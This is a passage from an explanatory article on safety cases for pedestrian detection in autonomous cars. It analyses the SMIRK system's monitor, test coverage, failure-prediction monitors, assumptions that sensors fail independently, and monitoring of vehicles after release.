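On its own, the detector found the road worker in 99.9% of images, more often than it found either of the other two people. The monitor then rejected thousands of these detections, probably because his work clothes differed from the clothes in its training data, which showed a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual.

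The monitor added 2,762 misses within 80 metres and the same number within 50 metres, so all of them involved people less than 50 metres away. The paper does not break down the road worker's images by distance, but all three figures walked the same routes, so each should appear in about 29,000 images within 50 metres. On that estimate, SMIRK missed nearly 9% of the road worker's images at that range, above the 7% limit. SMIRK passed because the requirement applied to all pedestrians together, and the other two figures brought the average down.

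Another design rule makes each rejection more serious. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames show. Borg and colleagues justify this by the limit of one object per scene. Later frames can therefore make up for a person YOLOv5 missed, but not for a person the monitor rejected. If the monitor rejects the road worker in 9% of first checks, the car fails to brake for him in about one encounter in 11.

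The scenario tests could easily have missed this. Four of them featured the road worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. A system that fails one time in 11 would pass all four about 68% of the time.

### Requirements and tests that do not match

Some of SMIRK's passes depend on how the team calculated the result. The "true positive rate" in the first row of the results table divides correct detections by all images, including those with no pedestrian. This error makes SMIRK look worse than it is. Within 80 metres, 5,880 of the 158,066 images showed nobody, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. If one image in ten had been empty, a perfect detector would have scored 90% and failed.

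Dividing by all images has the opposite effect on the limit for misses. It lowers the miss rate within 50 metres from 3.4% to the reported 3.2%. The difference is small only because few images were empty. If half the images had been empty, the reported miss rate would have been half the real one.

The false-positive requirement has a related weakness. The detector can mistake a shape for a person only in an image that contains a shape, and fewer than 4% of the images did. The detector alone mistook a pyramid for a person in about 165 images, which is 0.1% of all images but 2.8% of those without a pedestrian. On a real road, most objects that trigger the radar would not be people, so the 2.8% figure would be the better guide to ghost braking.

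The requirement about sequences has two different limits. In the text, 99% of five-frame sequences must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail. The results table allows 3%. With the monitor on, 2.3% of sequences failed, so SMIRK meets only the limit in the table. The detector alone would have met both. The contradiction remained when a journal published the safety case in 2023.

### Twenty-five drives for 2,430 combinations

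For the system tests, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. These settings can combine in 2,430 ways. The team used pairwise testing to choose 25 combinations, about 1%, in which every pair of settings, such as "child" and "crossing at right angles", occurs at least once. Pairwise testing is used because many software faults appear when two particular conditions occur together.

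But 25 tests cannot cover every pair of appearance and direction, because six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs and each test covers only one of them. In the list of scenarios, only the businesswoman moved straight towards the car, so no test covered the boy or the road worker doing so.

That head-on scenario was also one of the two that ended in a collision. The woman started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). SMIRK braked, but the car hit her at almost its initial speed. With the half-second delay and braking rate used in earlier examples, the car would have slowed to about 42 km/h before it reached her. The log records no delay between the radar's warning and the command to brake, so the time was probably lost in the radar or the brakes, not in the detector. In the other collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres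 away and the car slowed from 40 km/h to 11 km/h before impact.

Both drives counted as passes because the criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake, so the score of "25 out of 25" does not show that the car hit someone twice. The criterion is reasonable for testing the detector, but it is a weak basis for claiming that the whole system is safe.

In another 13 scenarios, geometric shapes crossed the car's path, and SMIRK never braked for them. The team repeated its scenarios, randomly changing each number by up to 10%, and reported that these passed too. Such changes test whether a result depends on an exact speed or distance, but they add nothing new to the road. Borg and colleagues point out that their simulation contains only what someone has scripted.

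### Monitors that predict a missed person

SMIRK's monitor checks for unfamiliar input, but only after YOLOv5 has reported a pedestrian, so it can remove false alarms but can't reveal a missed pedestrian. That is defensible in a car with a driver, who may still brake, but a driverless car needs warning of misses too.

More recent monitors are designed to give that warning. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a network to predict whether a YOLOv8 detector has missed anyone in an image. The network compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. Training brings the two sets of features close together for images in which the detector found everybody and pushes them apart for the rest. If the two sets differ too much for a new image, the monitor rejects the image as unsafe.

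The detector found 64.3% of the people in test images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor so that it would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people. At the same setting, three monitors that look for unfamiliar input raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, since many of the people whom detectors miss are in ordinary pictures.

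The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. Across six other collections, which included sketches, tattoos and bad weather, average recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. On the bad-weather collection, the closest to driving, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its own results table.

The monitor changes these percentages without changing how many people the detector finds. Suppose the images contain 1,000 people, of whom the detector finds 643. If the accepted images contain 600 people and the detector finds 507 of them, recall among accepted images is 84.5%. The rejected images contain the other 400 people, of whom the detector finds 136, so the total is still 643. The monitor's benefit depends entirely on what the car does when an image is rejected.

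The car could not slow down at every warning, because at ten frames per second, wrongly rejecting 5% of safe images means a false warning every two seconds. A developer could make the car wait for several warnings in a row, but it would then react later. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that running DINO alongside the detector adds considerable computing time, which they have not yet measured. They mention other approaches, including one that estimates the size of the detector's error instead of sorting images into safe and unsafe. With a graded estimate, a car could slow a little when the risk is slightly higher and brake only when it is severe.

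### From a detector to a whole car

Everyone in this debate agrees that recall matters, but they disagree about how much a developer may conclude from it. The York group is cautious. Hawkins and colleagues write that a model "does not generally allow for us to measure risk or safety directly", so the developer has to choose measurable substitutes and defend the choice. An AMLAS case supports a claim about a component in a particular vehicle and setting, and the York group has separate guidance for the complete system.

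Borg and colleagues go a little further, arguing that their evidence is sufficient to show that SMIRK's machine-learning component is safe within its ODD. The road worker case shows why this claim is open to dispute, even for such a small domain. The necessary evidence was available, but the argument used an average where it needed a separate result for each pedestrian figure.

Koopman and UL 4600 start with the safety of the whole vehicle. On this view, a recall figure is one piece of evidence for a much larger claim, and it matters only as far as the argument connects it to harm. Waymo takes a similar position in its published papers. Its 2023 paper on building a credible case for safety takes as its goal the absence of unreasonable risk for the whole driving system, and considers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software design, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates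 the fleet. The paper sets no public recall target for pedestrians.

Poor recall can be enough to reject a claim that the car is safe if nothing else finds the people the detector misses. Good recall supports such a claim only alongside evidence about everything else that connects the detector's performance to safety on the road, including how long misses last, how fast the car is going and what happens after a detection. In the fatal crash in Tempe, the software detected the woman more than five seconds before the car hit her.

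A developer that judges only the complete car, without measuring the detector's recall, may not know whether a good result came from the detector, the low speed or luck. If it then raises the speed or moves to a busier city, it cannot tell which of its evidence still applies. A system-level claim is easier to carry over to new conditions if the developer has also measured the parts.

### Multiplying the miss rates of two sensors

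Developers often answer doubts about one detector by pointing to a second. Mobileye's argument, described earlier, multiplies the miss rates of two channels on the assumption that they fail independently. Without that assumption, the formula is:

joint miss rate = camera's miss rate × share of the camera's misses that the lidar also misses

If the camera and the lidar each miss one person in 100, and their misses are independent, the car misses one person in 10,000. If a dark, wet coat makes a person harder for both sensors to detect, and the lidar misses one in ten of the people the camera misses, the car misses one in 1,000.

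The first case is hard to prove because testing for independence on the road takes as much driving as testing the joint miss rate directly. By the rule of three, to show that the lidar misses at most one in 100 of the people the camera misses, the developer needs about 300 people whom the camera missed, all of them detected by the lidar. The camera misses that many people in about 30,000 encounters. But 30,000 encounters without a joint miss would already show that both sensors miss the same person in at most one in 10,000 encounters.

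A developer can reduce the driving needed to collect camera misses by staging some, for example with people in dark clothes on a track. It then has to argue that the lidar detects real people whom the camera misses as reliably as it detects the staged ones.

Experience with ordinary software gives reason to doubt that two detection networks would fail independently. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, different people separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Two networks trained on recordings of the same few thousand children may fail in the same cases for a similar reason, even if one uses images and the other laser points.

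Hawkins and colleagues at York allow a lower requirement for the machine-learning component if parts of the vehicle that do not use machine learning provide a backup. For example, a radar that triggers braking for any solid object ahead could back up a camera. In SMIRK, however, the radar makes missed pedestrians more likely, because the car brakes only if radar and camera both detect the person. If each independently detected 98% of people, both would detect only about 96%.

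### Cases nobody has listed

A safety case has to cover situations that its writers did not foresee. AMLAS does this by describing how conditions can vary. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The detector has to maintain its performance across all 1,728 combinations. These include many situations that no one has photographed, but not a sign with a sticker that changes its wording, unless someone counts that as damage. The York group accepts that nobody can supply every possible input, and says that proving an ODD complete is a matter for further research.

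The SMIRK team limited unexpected encounters by making the ODD very small. That works only if the system can detect when it has left the ODD. An early version of the monitor examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not tell shapes from people because a small object hardly changed the whole image. The team then switched to examining the area around each detected person. This let the monitor reject the shapes, but the final version no longer examines the rest of the scene, and it examines nothing when the detector finds nobody.

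Koopman argues that rare surprises have a heavy tail, so he doubts that longer lists will be enough. He would have the safety case assume that surprises will continue and include a measurement of how often they occur. Nobody can establish whether the list is complete, but fleet data can show whether new kinds of failure are still appearing and how fast. The weakness of this measurement is that it leaves out any surprise the car did not detect.

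Waymo relies more on its fleet's experience, which it uses to update its simulations and list of hazards. That experience is weaker evidence whenever the company enters a city where the weather, clothing or road-crossing habits are different.

### Finishing the case after release

No affordable amount of testing can confirm a very low miss rate before deployment, so some of the evidence has to come from vehicles already on the road. The dispute is about how much of that evidence a developer may leave until after deployment.

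In 2020 Koopman and Michael Wagner, an engineer who works with him on safety, proposed a "positive trust balance". A developer could release a vehicle with less statistical proof than traditional methods require if it had tested as much as practicable, engineered the system rigorously and built a strong safety culture. In return, it would have to commit to strict monitoring in the field. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are a way to do this monitoring. Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case and has a threshold. If the threshold is crossed, the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

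Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that the car detects a pedestrian too late for comfortable braking in at most one encounter in 1,000. A fleet with 20,000 encounters in a month should record no more than about 20 late detections. If it records 35, the excess is probably not due to chance, and the developer has to investigate or restrict the cars. Late detections are much more common than collisions, so counting them gives a much earlier warning.

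It is less useful for complete misses. At the rates assumed in earlier examples, a fleet that drives 50 million miles in three months has about 5,000 critical encounters. A detector that just meets the limit of one miss in 15,000 would miss one person every nine months on average. If a software update made it ten times worse, we would expect about three misses and one or two collisions in three months. The indicator would detect the decline, but only after vehicles had missed people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

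In its 2023 paper, Waymo also treats safety as something a developer keeps establishing after release. The company predicts before release that the risk will be acceptable, and results from the road then increase or reduce its confidence in that prediction. A second paper, from 2025, describes how a company can weigh the remaining risk before approving each new release. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published the outline of its own safety case in 2021, and one of the main claims in it is that the vehicles improve continuously.

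Both approaches are easier to defend when the fleet grows slowly, because a hundred cars with a hidden fault will do less harm before anyone notices it than 10,000 would. Field data can then raise confidence in a claim that already had good support at release. But a company can't use later data to justify having released cars with no support for the claim, because those data come too late to protect the first pedestrians who encounter the cars.

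It also matters who checks the argument. The papers by Waymo and Aurora explain the companies' reasoning but omit some of the evidence, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations. Liability is one obstacle to fuller disclosure. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply responsibility, even for a system that exists only in a simulator, and the team removed most traces of who had contributed what. But it did publish its counts for each slice and distance, so readers can find the road worker by subtracting one row from another.
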